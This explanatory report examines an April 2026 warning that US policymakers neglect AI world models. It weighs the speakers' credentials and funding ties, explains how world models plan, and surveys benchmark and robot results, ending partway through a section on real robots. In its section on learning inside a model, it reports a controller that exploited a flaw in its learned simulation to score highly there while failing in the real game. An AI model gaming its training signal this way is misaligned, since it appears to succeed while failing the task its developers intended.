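# The April 2026 warning that US policymakers underestimate world models

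## What did the researchers warn of in April 2026?

A world model is an AI system that represents an environment and predicts how it will change, especially in response to an action. The environment can be a living room, a stretch of road or a factory floor. Most of the AI that the public has encountered so far relies instead on large language models (LLMs), which developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, released in 2022, made LLMs famous. World models have begun to draw attention too. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude?*, a newspaper column of 23 April, reported that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent had each released a world model in the previous two weeks.

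On the same day, the technology news site The Decoder published *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models*, a summary of a feature in Politico, an outlet that covers Washington. According to the article, US policymakers ignored warnings about LLMs before ChatGPT came out and are now doing the same with world models, while China pulls ahead in robotics. The Decoder names two people who spoke to Politico: Russell Wald of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and Blaine Fisher of Tulane University.

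This account relies on The Decoder's summary rather than Politico's own text. The summary is short and paraphrases both men without quoting either, so it may omit a qualification that one of them made to Politico.

### The terms

*World Models* (Fisher, 2025), an essay written for Tulane about four months before the warning, illustrates this kind of prediction with the example of crossing a street. People don't need equations to do this, because they have a feel for how fast cars go and how long they take to stop, and they imagine what will happen if they step off the kerb now or wait three seconds. A machine with a world model does something similar. It takes in pictures of the road, considers a possible action, and predicts where the cars will be if it goes ahead. An LLM can write a sensible paragraph about crossing roads, but it is trained to produce text rather than to predict how cars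 will move.

Companies that build world models disagree about what counts as one, according to Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026). The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who runs one of those companies, calls the term overloaded, according to Fortune (2026). She sorts world models by output into renderers, which produce views of a world; simulators, which produce its underlying state and physics; and planners, which produce actions. This ambiguity affects the warning because the term covers both a program that draws explorable scenes for a film studio and one that steers a drone, and it matters little if legislators don't know about the first.

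Physical AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as in robots, drones and self-driving cars. In China it is usually called embodied AI, and the two terms mean the same thing here. (The Decoder uses "physical AI" more broadly, to include simulations of molecules for drug development.) Physical AI overlaps with world models, but many robots run on other kinds of software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes embodied AI systems that typically use an LLM as the backbone for language and reasoning, with added modules for vision and action. So the break between an age of language models and an age of world models is less clean than the warning suggests.

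A humanoid robot is a robot with roughly human form, usually two legs and two arms. The term refers only to the body, not to what controls it. A humanoid can simply repeat a fixed routine, and very capable physical AI can drive a lorry. A country could therefore lead in building humanoids but trail in world models, or the reverse. The warning moves rather quickly between humanoids and world models.

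### Who said what

Wald makes most of the claims. According to The Decoder, he says he warned Congress about LLMs before ChatGPT and was ignored. He believes the pattern is repeating, since many lawmakers don't know what a world model is. He also fears that if a breakthrough in world models comes, the United States will lack the supply chains for the hardware these systems need, a bottleneck like the one it faced with 5G mobile networks. He thinks world models pose risks to society well beyond the familiar ones from LLMs and so need a different kind of governance, above all on privacy, labour markets and national security.

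Wald discusses that last point in an interview published in August, Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026). He says that language models mostly raise information risks, such as misinformation, bias and breach of copyright, while errors in a world model that guides a robot or a vehicle "can injure, destroy property, or cost lives."

Fisher told Politico that keeping up with language models' demand for data was already a struggle, and that world models also need physical hardware such as robots. He also warned that people could retreat into virtual worlds with lifelike physics and AI avatars, and predicted that some won't want to leave home. He had raised a similar worry in the 2025 essay, where he imagined software that shows people a thousand variants of their own lives until their real life feels disappointing by comparison. He was more measured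 there, presenting this as what happens at the extremes, and thought that moderate use could help people reflect on their choices.

Several of the article's most striking statements come from neither man. The Decoder attributes to unnamed researchers the belief that world models could prove as transformative as LLMs, and cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, among those who see them as a core building block for advanced systems. The statement that China is "already pulling ahead in robotics" appears in the introduction without attribution. The article supports it with the example of a two-legged robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, which had recently beaten the human record for the half-marathon. Wald's remark about supply chains is consistent with a Chinese lead, but he does not say in it that China is ahead.

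The call for a national robotics strategy comes from the US technology industry. Companies and trade associations had made much the same request at a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Robotics Need US Strategy to Stave Off China, Industry Says* (2026). One witness, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, said that winning would take a "whole-of-government approach". These firms may be right that the country needs a strategy to support their industry, but they would also be the first to benefit from it.

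### How much weight the two speakers can bear

The warning is the judgement of two named people. In The Decoder's account, neither cites a study, a survey of lawmakers or a count of hearings and bills. Their judgement can still be good evidence if their backgrounds make them well placed to judge.

Wald, a policy specialist, is HAI's executive director. The Decoder calls him its "director", but that post belongs to James Landay, according to Stanford HAI's *All News at HAI*. From 2016 to 2020 Wald handled government relations for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, covering national security, cyber and technology policy, according to Stanford Law School. He then became HAI's first director of policy, and held that role and a broader policy post between 2020 and 2022, according to the Milken Institute's profile *Russell Wald*. Talking to governments about AI was therefore his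 job in the years he describes. His institute also runs a boot camp on AI for Congress, according to Stanford HAI. He is a first-hand witness to his claim that he warned Congress without success, but also an interested one, since he is describing how other people received his own advice. His claim that many lawmakers have never heard of world models is an impression that may well be accurate, but he gives no figure to support it.

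The headline's word "researchers" describes Fisher less clearly. Tulane University's profile *Blaine Fisher* lists him as a senior instructional technology specialist. He administers the university's online learning system, trains staff in AI and other tools, and teaches courses that include Applied Artificial Intelligence and The Ethics of Technology Through Science Fiction. His doctorate is in geography and anthropology, specializing in Maya archaeology, and he uses drones and laser mapping in wetland restoration. His essay explains world models well, but his background gives him no special authority on the data needs of AI laboratories or on what Congress knows. His remarks on virtual worlds are best read as those of an educated observer.

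Neither man builds world models or robots. They may still be right, and the people who do build these systems have a financial interest in them.

### The interests involved

The Decoder cites LeCun on the importance of world models, and he founded AMI Labs to develop them. The company raised $1.03 billion in what Techstrong calls Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first substantial funding). Li, the founding director of HAI, is on partial leave from Stanford and is co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, which raised $1 billion in February 2026 from investors including Nvidia.

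HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, both of which develop world models. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) discloses this funding. HAI published the policy brief three months after the warning, with Wald as one of its two lead authors and Li as another author. Nvidia has thus donated to the institute that employs Wald and invested in the company that HAI's founding director runs.

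Stanford HAI's general policy is that no outside entity sets its research agenda or determines the outcome or dissemination of its research, and Zhang and colleagues repeat this assurance for their brief. HAI also says it seeks money from many kinds of source so as not to depend on any one of them. Under Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program*, however, a corporate member that pays $5 million a year gets the use of an annual fund of $1.155 million for research and other activities at Stanford "aligned with our members' AI and ML priorities" (ML is machine learning). This is compatible with the policy, because a company can pay for work on a subject it cares about and have no say over the findings. If donors have any influence under such an arrangement, it would probably show in the choice of subjects, which is what the claim that world models deserve more attention is about.

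These interests give a fairly clear reason to say that world models matter. They give a less clear reason to support Wald's call for a new kind of governance, because stricter testing or privacy rules would apply to World Labs, Nvidia and Google, among others. There is also an academic interest, since universities would be among the main users of a National AI Research Resource, a publicly backed pool of computing and data for researchers. Wald co-wrote a 2021 publication on building one, and in the August interview with Stanford HAI he wanted public investment under the same scheme to extend to shared robot data. Fisher teaches and consults on AI, so he may benefit from public interest in the subject, but Tulane mentions no link to a world-model company.

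People's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but not to reject it. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, makes an argument similar to HAI's about a policy debate that has treated LLMs as the whole of AI.

### The claims that can be tested

Some of the warning can't be checked against evidence yet, but five claims are firmer. The Decoder's account mentions no poll of Congress on world models, and Fisher's prediction about people who stay indoors includes no date or number.

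1. World models are important, perhaps as important as LLMs. This is a forecast, but what present systems can and cannot do bears on it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as "enormous" the gap between impressive demonstrations and millions of affordable robots that act independently.

2. China is ahead in robotics. The answer may change with the measure, whether that is robots sold, robots at work in factories, patents, parts or the quality of the software. A half-marathon record is evidence about legs, motors and batteries, and rather weak evidence about anything else.

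3. The United States depends on foreign hardware, and would do so even if it had the best world models. Wald's version is conditional on a breakthrough, but the dependence itself either exists today or does not, and trade and supplier data can settle much of it.

4. World models bring new risks. The test here is one of addition. Cameras, drones and chatbots already threaten privacy and jobs and already serve armies, so the claim needs some harm that world models create or make markedly worse.

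5. Officials have neglected the subject. This is really a pair of claims, one about the years before ChatGPT and one about the present, and the second could be false even if the first is true. The March hearing shows that at least one House subcommittee was listening to robotics companies five weeks before the warning appeared. Whether its members were also thinking about world models, and whether anything came of it, is another matter.

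Some of the five claims could be true even if others are false. For example, Congress may have been slow to notice world models even if they turn out to matter little, and China may lead in robots whose software doesn't use them.

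## How does a world model work?

The warning's claim that world models may matter as much as LLMs rests on the world models' ability to test an action before a machine takes it. A program that can predict where a push will send a cup can compare several pushes, and a robot can then carry out the best one. Most designs work this way, but they differ considerably in what they predict and what their training rewards.

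### The loop

For example, a program for a robot arm with a camera receives an observation, the camera image, at each moment t. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the image into a latent state zₜ, a compressed internal description that the model uses to make predictions. The latent state is a set of numbers without labels such as "cup" or "edge", and training determines what the numbers represent.

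A single image doesn't show how fast an object is moving or what is behind it, so many models also keep a running memory of earlier images and actions (Oh, 2026, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*). Here, zₜ includes that memory to keep the formulas short.

A dynamics model then predicts what comes next. Given the latent state and a possible action aₜ, it produces

p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

which is the probability of each possible next state if the robot takes that action now. It gives probabilities because the same action can turn out in more than one way. The program picks a next state according to these probabilities, feeds it back in with the next action, and repeats. Researchers call the resulting chain of predicted states a rollout.

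The predicted states in a rollout have to be converted into a form that a person or machine can use. A decoder can turn them back into pictures for a person to look at. A scoring function turns them into a number, such as the predicted reward in a game or the distance from a goal, which a robot can use without the pictures.

Finally, a planner uses the scores to choose a sequence of actions. It could try a thousand random sequences and keep the best. A common refinement is the cross-entropy method, which *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) describes. The planner samples some sequences, runs each through the model, and samples again around those that scored best. After several rounds, the robot carries out the best sequence, or often just its first action. The program then takes a new image and plans again from that image instead of from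 the model's prediction.

Oh points out that this arrangement separates knowledge of how the world behaves from the choice of what to do. Developers can set a new task by changing the scoring function without changing the dynamics model. A robot that learned one task purely by trial and error would have to learn the next from scratch.

### A cup on a table

The following example is invented and much simpler than a real system. A cup stands 30 cm along a table whose edge is at 50 cm, and a robot has to move it to about 45 cm with one quick push. Once the cup leaves the hand at speed v, it slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between cup and table. The model learned on tables where μ was about 0.4, so it predicts slides for that level of friction.

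| Speed of push | Predicted stop (μ = 0.4) | Stop if μ is really 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 38.2 cm | 40.9 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 42.7 cm | 47.0 cm |
| 1.1 m/s | 45.4 cm | Over the edge |
| 1.3 m/s | Over the edge | Over the edge |

The planner picks 1.1 m/s, with a predicted stop at 45.4 cm. On a slightly more slippery table, where μ is 0.3, the cup needs 20.6 cm to stop, but the edge is only 20 cm away. The cup reaches the edge at about 18 cm a second and falls off.

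The planner made the best choice that the prediction allowed. The error came from a property of the table that a camera can't see directly. Planning again wouldn't help, because the robot has already let go of the cup. The robot would do better to keep its hand on the cup and move it a centimetre at a time, taking a new image after each step.

Probabilities also help in choosing a speed. Suppose the model treated 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 as equally likely values of μ. A planner that heavily penalized falls would then choose 1.0 m/s. At that speed, the cup would stop somewhat short of the target on most tables but would not fall off any of them.

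### Learning inside the model's own predictions

Some designs do most of this trying-out in advance, during training. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) showed how in *World Models*, a paper with the same title as Fisher's later essay. They recorded 10,000 rounds of a racing game with random driving. One network learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers and was trained to redraw the frame accurately from them. A second learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the driver's action. Only the controller, which steered the car, received the score and learned from it. The controller had 867 adjustable values, compared with about 4.8 million in the two networks that made up the world model.

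Ha and Schmidhuber next used a shooting game in which the player dodges fireballs. This time the controller trained entirely inside the world model's predictions. When they moved it to the real game, it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, more than the 750 that counted as solving the task.

In other runs, the predictions had little randomness and the monsters in the model never fired. The controller survived for an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, which was slightly worse than random play. Its training rewarded survival in the model, even when the controller survived by exploiting a flaw. More randomness made the flaws harder to exploit. At the best setting, the score fell to 918 in the model and rose to 1,092 in the real game. The same weakness can affect any system that developers train or test in a learned simulation.

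The Dreamer series of programs developed this approach. The first version, in *Dream to Control* (2019), learned to choose actions that maximize the total reward expected in imagined rollouts, with later rewards counting for less. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, whose world model trains on a sum of three losses (a loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce):

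total loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss is low when the model reconstructs its input well and correctly predicts the reward and whether the game continues. The dynamics loss is low when the model forecasts the latent state that the encoder will produce from the next observation. The representation loss pushes the encoder towards states that are easy to forecast. Taken too far, the last two losses would favour a latent state that never changes, which is very easy to forecast but useless as a description. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch each of them off once it falls below a small threshold, so that training concentrates on the prediction loss.

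Two more networks, an actor and a critic, learn from the imagined rollouts, which run for 16 steps. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the reward to come after the rollout ends. During play, the actor picks each action immediately, without searching through alternatives, so Dreamer has no planner like the one in the cup example. Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations.

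### Video that responds to actions

Google's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos generate video that changes in response to someone's actions. They learn from video, which is plentiful, but most of it has no record of anyone's actions. Footage of a person playing a game, for example, doesn't show which buttons they pressed.

*Genie* (2024) gets around this by inferring the actions. One network turns video frames into tokens, small units that a model can process much as an LLM processes pieces of words. A latent action model compares successive frames and infers a code for the action connecting them. The dynamics model is trained to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. After training, a user can supply the code, and the model generates the next frame accordingly.

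Genie 3, the 2025 version, makes 24 frames a second from a text prompt, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. It generates each frame from up to a minute of earlier ones. It needs that history when the user turns round because it has no separate map of the scene. Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it adds sound and is open only to selected testers.

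Cosmos is meant for robots and vehicles. Nvidia (2026), in *Cosmos 3*, describes a single network that handles text, images, video, sound and actions. Its engineers take recordings that pair video with actions, add random noise to one part or another, and train the network to recover the original. (Strictly, the network predicts the direction of change from noise to clean data, a method called flow matching.) The choice of what to hide sets the task:

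- With clean actions and noisy video, the network learns to predict what an action will lead to. Nvidia calls this forward dynamics.
- With clean video and noisy actions, it learns to infer which action produced a change, or inverse dynamics.
- With both noisy, it learns to produce an action together with a video of the expected result. This is the policy mode.

Nvidia converts the controls of different machines into a common format based on changes in position. The same network can then learn from a car's movement, a robot's grip and a person's hand movements at once.

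Cosmos 3 is one of the leading American world models, but the two versions that Nvidia released in June 2026 both build on models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They start from Qwen3-VL, a model for language and images, and use a video encoder from Wan2.2. This doesn't show which country is ahead, but it suggests that the rivalry is less clear-cut than the warning describes.

This kind of training rewards a network for predictions that resemble a recording. A predicted cup with the wrong reflection counts as an error, and so does one that stops in the wrong place, but the objective doesn't take into account that the second error is the one that breaks the cup. With enough video, the network may well learn good physics, because good physics helps it match the recordings, but it also has to use some of its capacity to predict reflections.

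### Prediction without pictures

LeCun's alternative is to leave out details such as reflections. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the model predicts the latent state of a scene without redrawing it. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun co-wrote, gives the example of leaves on a tree. A model that predicts pixels must guess where each leaf will be, which is practically impossible and usually irrelevant. A JEPA can ignore the leaves and still predict the path of a moving object.

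V-JEPA 2 trained in two stages. For the first, the team used more than a million hours of internet video and hid patches of each clip. The network had to predict the latent description of the hidden patches:

loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

Here x is the clip with patches missing and y is the full clip. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and the bars stand for the size of the difference. E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Without this or a similar precaution, training could drive the loss to zero by giving every video the same description, a failure called collapse. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that LeCun also co-wrote, instead prevents collapse by adding a term to the loss that keeps the latent states spread out.

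In the second stage, Assran and colleagues added actions. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video. They call this video "unlabeled" because it has no rewards or task descriptions, but it includes the arm's position in each frame. They calculated the actions from those positions, so the video counts as action-labelled data here. Zhang, Wald and colleagues say such data is the scarcest input for world models. V-JEPA 2 is evidence that a model can learn a lot from a small amount of it if the model trains on ordinary video first.

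The robot gets its goal as a photograph of the desired result. In one comparison, the planner sampled 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds, chose the one whose predicted latent state came closest to that of the photograph, carried it out, and planned again. This took 16 seconds per action, which is slow for a movement of at most 13 cm. An earlier version of Cosmos took four minutes on the same type of graphics card and tried only a tenth as many candidates. The comparison comes from JEPA's developers, and nobody seems to have used Cosmos to control a robot before, so it may not have performed at its best.

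*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) offers a cleaner test, in a small simulated environment. It compared two models that used the same predictive network and differed only in their target. One predicted the future latent state, and the other predicted the future observation. The latent version held up better as the researchers added noise and lengthened the tasks, and its lead was largest on tasks that needed 25 planning steps. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites further work in which prediction, rather than redrawing, made latent states useful for choosing actions. *RoboJEPA* (2026) has since applied the approach to larger predictors and to data from several types of robot.

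The approach has drawbacks. A person can see when a cup passes through a table in a generated video, but can't inspect a latent state this way unless someone trains a separate decoder. The planner also relies on distances between latent states, so if the encoder has dropped a detail that matters for the task, the planner can't recover it. Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 was sensitive to the camera's position, and they tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

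### Explicit scenes and physics engines

All these designs learn their physics from recordings. A physics engine, by contrast, needs no training, because engineers write the laws of motion into the program, which then calculates how objects move and collide. The scene description lists each object's shape, mass and friction, so an engineer can look up and correct the value of μ in the cup example. Genie and V-JEPA 2 have no dedicated number for friction.

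Engineers already use such simulations widely, for instance to model factories and cities on Nvidia's Omniverse platform. But each environment takes slow, specialist work to build, as Zhang, Wald and colleagues note. Learned models can help by generating the scene. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Li describes how Marble, a product of her company World Labs, turns text, images, video or a rough spatial sketch into a 3D environment. Marble produces a set of Gaussian splats, soft blobs of colour that together look like the scene from any angle. It also produces a collision mesh, a surface that a physics engine can use to calculate which objects touch.

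This combination can fail if the generated shapes are wrong. Li warns that they may look right but cut through themselves or have the wrong scale. If a generated table is too long, the engine will calculate the cup's slide correctly but put the table's edge in the wrong place. There is also far less 3D data with physical measurements than ordinary video, and simulating solid objects, liquids and cloth together still takes a lot of computation.

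### Models that copy movements

Many robots work without a world model. A vision-language-action model, usually built on an LLM, maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. Developers often train one by imitation. People operate the robot by remote control, and the model learns to reproduce their movements. Assran and colleagues included Octo, a model of this kind, in their comparisons.

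Given the cup, such a model would produce roughly the push that its human demonstrators used in similar scenes. It would not predict where the cup would stop, so it couldn't compare the risks of different pushes. But it needs no search, and it can take instructions in words, whereas V-JEPA 2 needed a photograph. A world model also doesn't necessarily have more information about the table. If both models learned on tables with more friction than this one, both may push the cup over the edge.

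World-action models, such as Cosmos 3 in its policy mode, join the two approaches by predicting the movement and its result together. They are attractive because a network can learn how things move from ordinary video, and then needs fewer robot recordings to learn how to move them. But a model that outputs one action and one expected result hasn't compared that action with any other. To make that comparison, a developer would still have to generate several actions and score them.

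### What counts as a world model?

Li divides world models into renderers, simulators and planners, based on a loop that textbooks have long used. An agent acts, changes the state of the world, and receives a partial observation of that state. Renderers output the observation, simulators output the state, and planners output the action. The classifications of Genie 3 and vision-language-action models below come from World Labs, and the others apply Li's definitions.

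| Design | What training rewards | Place in Li's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Redrawing the input and forecasting states and rewards, then choosing actions with high imagined reward | Planner |
| Genie | Matching the next frame of a video | Renderer |
| Cosmos 3 | Recovering recorded video and actions from noise | Renderer or planner, depending on the mode |
| V-JEPA 2 with its planner | Forecasting latent states | Planner |
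| Physics engine | Nothing; engineers write the rules | Simulator |
| Vision-language-action model | Matching a demonstrator's movements | Planner |

Some models don't fit neatly into these categories. V-JEPA 2 predicts states, but not ones that an architect or a physics engine could use, so its predictor isn't a simulator in Li's sense. Marble is even harder to classify. Li's essay presents it as a first move into simulation, but the brief a month later by Zhang, Wald and colleagues, including Li, lists it as a renderer.

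The more serious disagreement is over what a world model is for. Like Li, Oh complains that researchers use the term inconsistently. Li accepts all three kinds and calls simulation the most consequential, because faithful geometry and physics can support both pictures and actions. The papers LeCun has co-written start from the agent. Zhang, Terver and colleagues define a world model as one that learns how an environment changes so that an agent can predict, understand and plan. A program that turns a text prompt into a drone shot of a city hardly qualifies under that definition, though Li counts it as a renderer. LeCun's approach also gives geometry no special role, and it is kept in the latent state only if it helps prediction. Assran and colleagues are willing to call Cosmos a world model, so the dispute isn't simply about pixels.

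Oh also describes a looser usage that covers any network that has learned regularities about the world, even without a separate dynamics model. Under this usage, some language models could count as world models.

### How errors grow

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a small error early on affects everything after it. If each step made the existing error 5% larger, an error of 1 cm would grow to about 11.5 cm after 50 steps (1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5) and to more than a metre after 100. The 5% is only an illustration. A collision can magnify a tiny difference in angle much faster, while friction brings objects to rest and may shrink some errors.

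Part of the problem is that developers usually train the predictor one step at a time on true states from a recording, so it isn't trained on inputs that contain its own errors. Assran and colleagues added a second loss for predictions that run two steps ahead on the model's own output. They still found that accuracy fell as the model predicted further ahead, and that the search for a good sequence of actions became harder. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100 sequences of two steps and 10⁵⁰ sequences of fifty.

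Replanning often and looking less far ahead both limit how much errors grow. Over Dreamer's 16 steps, an error growing at the same 5% per step would increase only about 2.2-fold, and the critic estimates the rewards after that. But some tasks require first moving away from the goal. To put a cup on a shelf, a robot may have to reach away from the shelf to pick up the cup. V-JEPA 2 managed tasks like this when given extra photographs of the intermediate stages.

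Zhang, Terver and colleagues have the model produce the intermediate stages itself. H-JEPA stacks several world models, each of which takes steps twice as long as the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the first state on that route becomes the target for the level beneath. This repeats down to the lowest level, which issues motor commands. With three levels, 12 steps at the top cover the same time as 48 at the bottom. If error grows by 5% a step, taking 12 steps instead of 48 would cut its total growth from about 10-fold to 1.8-fold. This optimistically assumes that the long steps are as accurate as the short ones.

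In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels retained the robot's location but not the position of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. Planning in fewer steps explains only part of this improvement, because a rival planner with the same time steps but a single latent space for all levels succeeded little more than half as often. Measuring progress by the robot's place in the maze, regardless of its pose, apparently helps.

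The extra levels did not help in every task. A third level made the results worse when the task was pushing a T-shaped block. The researchers attributed this to short recordings, because a three-level model needs longer clips to train on and only 58% of the single-level model's training data was long enough.

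## How well do world models work today?

LLMs became important because a single program could help many people with many tasks. No world model does that yet. Current results can't settle whether world models will matter as much, but they show how well the technology works and how fast it is improving. Most of the good results come from simulation, though real robots have also improved a lot in the past year.

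### How long does a generated world last?

A house in a generated world should still be there when the player walks away and comes back. Google's Genie models are the best-known attempt at this. According to *Genie 3*, a NeurIPS keynote abstract, the 2025 version stays consistent "for minutes of continuous interaction". US subscribers to Google's top AI plan could try it from January 2026, when Rivas, Breece and Chambers announced a public prototype in *Project Genie*.

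Reports differ on how much longer a Genie 4 session can last than a Genie 3 one. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites The Verge for a limit of two minutes, twice that of the Genie 3 prototype. Google DeepMind's own page, *Genie 4*, gives "around a minute of continuous interaction". One figure may describe the model at its best and the other what users get. Either way, most of the progress since Genie 3 has been in realism, sound and the ability to change a scene while it runs.

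Google DeepMind also lists the model's remaining flaws. Details drift and objects may change or vanish, more noticeably as a session goes on or after several complicated edits. The model struggles when several independent characters interact, and it can't reproduce real places exactly. A film-maker can tolerate most of these flaws, but they are a bigger problem for a robot that practises in such a world. The robot learns the wrong grip if a mug changes shape halfway through, and many household jobs take longer than a minute.

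Even so, Google is trying out Genie 4 for robotics. A language model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions, and Genie 4 draws a robot carrying them out. Google DeepMind's page doesn't compare the result with a real robot, so it doesn't show whether the plan would work.

### Does realistic video mean correct physics?

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained models on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding balls, where the laws of motion determine what happens next. The models were almost perfect on scenes like those in their training data, and larger training sets helped them with new combinations of familiar elements. They failed on speeds and sizes outside the range they had seen. They seemed to imitate the most similar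 training example instead of applying a rule, and to prioritise colour over speed when matching examples.

Today's video models are far larger and their mistakes are harder to spot, but *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey of Architectures, Methodologies, Reasoning Paradigms, and Applications* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about them. In their videos, objects generally fall and liquids flow because they do in the training footage, but nothing in the models enforces the laws of physics. The survey leaves open whether training on video can ever be enough, or whether a model has to act on the world and observe the results.

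The evidence is also hard to interpret because most video models take a text prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall because the prompt describes it falling. Genie 4, Google's most advanced world model, is even harder to assess because Gemini models interpret the user's prompts and plan how events should unfold. Huxiu gives the example of a kitchen where a stove catches fire, after which smoke should appear and the sprinklers should come on. If Genie 4 gets this right, that may be partly because a language model learned about kitchen fires from text. Its reliance on Gemini makes Genie 4 a poor example of a technology that replaces LLMs.

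Benchmarks have had difficulty with physics too. *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 350 prompts from fields such as driving, robotics and animation. People scored each video out of ten: up to three points for following the instruction, two for visual quality, and one for each of five physical laws it respected. A video lost a point if, say, solid objects passed through each other. The Chinese model Kling came first with an average of 8.82. The last-place model averaged 5.83 but earned the gravity point in 94% of its videos, slightly more often than Kling, so the gravity score is evidently a poor guide to which model is better.

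All 14 models are now old, and the method has a limitation that newer models won't remove: its prompts contain words and pictures but no motor commands. In the previous section's example of the cup on the table, a video in which the cup stops at 45 cm looks as physically plausible as one in which it slides off the edge. A viewer who doesn't know the friction can't tell which video is right, but a robot needs to know.

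Another benchmark, *WorldScore* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which Fei-Fei Li co-wrote, rates generated scenes on control, quality and movement, so it mostly tests what Li calls renderers. *WorldArena* (2026) also tests whether a model is useful for robot tasks, and its results suggest that models that generate good-looking video aren't always useful for those tasks. World-model developers lack the widely accepted shared tests that LLM developers have long had. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence examined 102 public benchmarks for world models, robots, drones and self-driving cars and found them fragmented, according to *世界模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Some teams that built the benchmarks were also competing on them.

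### Planning in simulation

Planning gives a clearer measure, because the program either reaches its goal or doesn't. In H-JEPA's maze, success rose from 18% to 73%, which is a large gain, but the task is small. The simulated robot works from an overhead image of 64 by 64 pixels. The test used 50 tasks and three separately trained sets of models. Adding a fourth level of planning lowered success to 63%, though part of that drop could be chance because there were so few runs.

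Zhang, Terver and colleagues used four simulated environments for planning, all with a fixed camera and background. They also trained H-JEPA on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings with varied rooms and lighting. The extra level improved the plans on DROID, but the researchers only checked those plans against recordings and didn't have a robot carry them out. The results are good evidence that planning at several timescales helps, but they don't yet show what a robot could do in someone's kitchen.

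Other researchers soon improved on H-JEPA's maze result without changing its trained world models. *CriticJEPA* (2026) adds networks that propose better candidate plans, so the world model is mostly used to evaluate them. This raised the success rate and reduced the computation needed. Some of H-JEPA's failures therefore came from the search for a plan, so its score understated the quality of its predictions.

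Several papers from October and November 2026 report gains of similar size:

- Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, separate the choice of where to go next from the choice of how to move. Their planner did 135% better than one with a single level, which means its score more than doubled.
- Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, reports a model that proposes actions and then checks them with its own predictions. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. It also planned 32 times faster.
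- Chen (2026), in *Fast-JEPA*, reaches 96.5% on average across four standard tasks. On a new test where conditions shift away from those in training, the average is 73.8%.

Long tasks and changed conditions remain the weak spots even in these results. A 46% success rate on long tasks is a big improvement on 11%, but a robot with that rate would still fail more than half the time.

The approach still has a long way to go on problems harder than toy ones, such as driving. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) found that existing latent world models were either accurate enough for driving but too slow, or fast but too inaccurate to plan with. A new version compared 256 possible paths in 0.8 seconds. With a goal 20 metres ahead, it ended up 4.0 metres from the goal on average, or 2.8 metres when it could choose among 8,192 paths. Even the smaller error is most of the width of a traffic lane. The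 planner was also given, as its goal, the view that the car's camera would later record, which no real car has in advance.

The same model was more useful for improving another system. When Choromanska reused part of it in a system that learned to drive by imitation, the system's score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 80.2 to 85.4. When the world model did the planning alone, with no training in how to drive, it scored at most 72.9.

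### Results on real robots

Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 at a robotics conference in Texas on 9 November 2026 (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*, Nvidia's blog). It is a world-action model, like Cosmos 3 in its policy mode. Nvidia's figures for it come from physical machines, and Yi (2026) reports them in some detail in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu.

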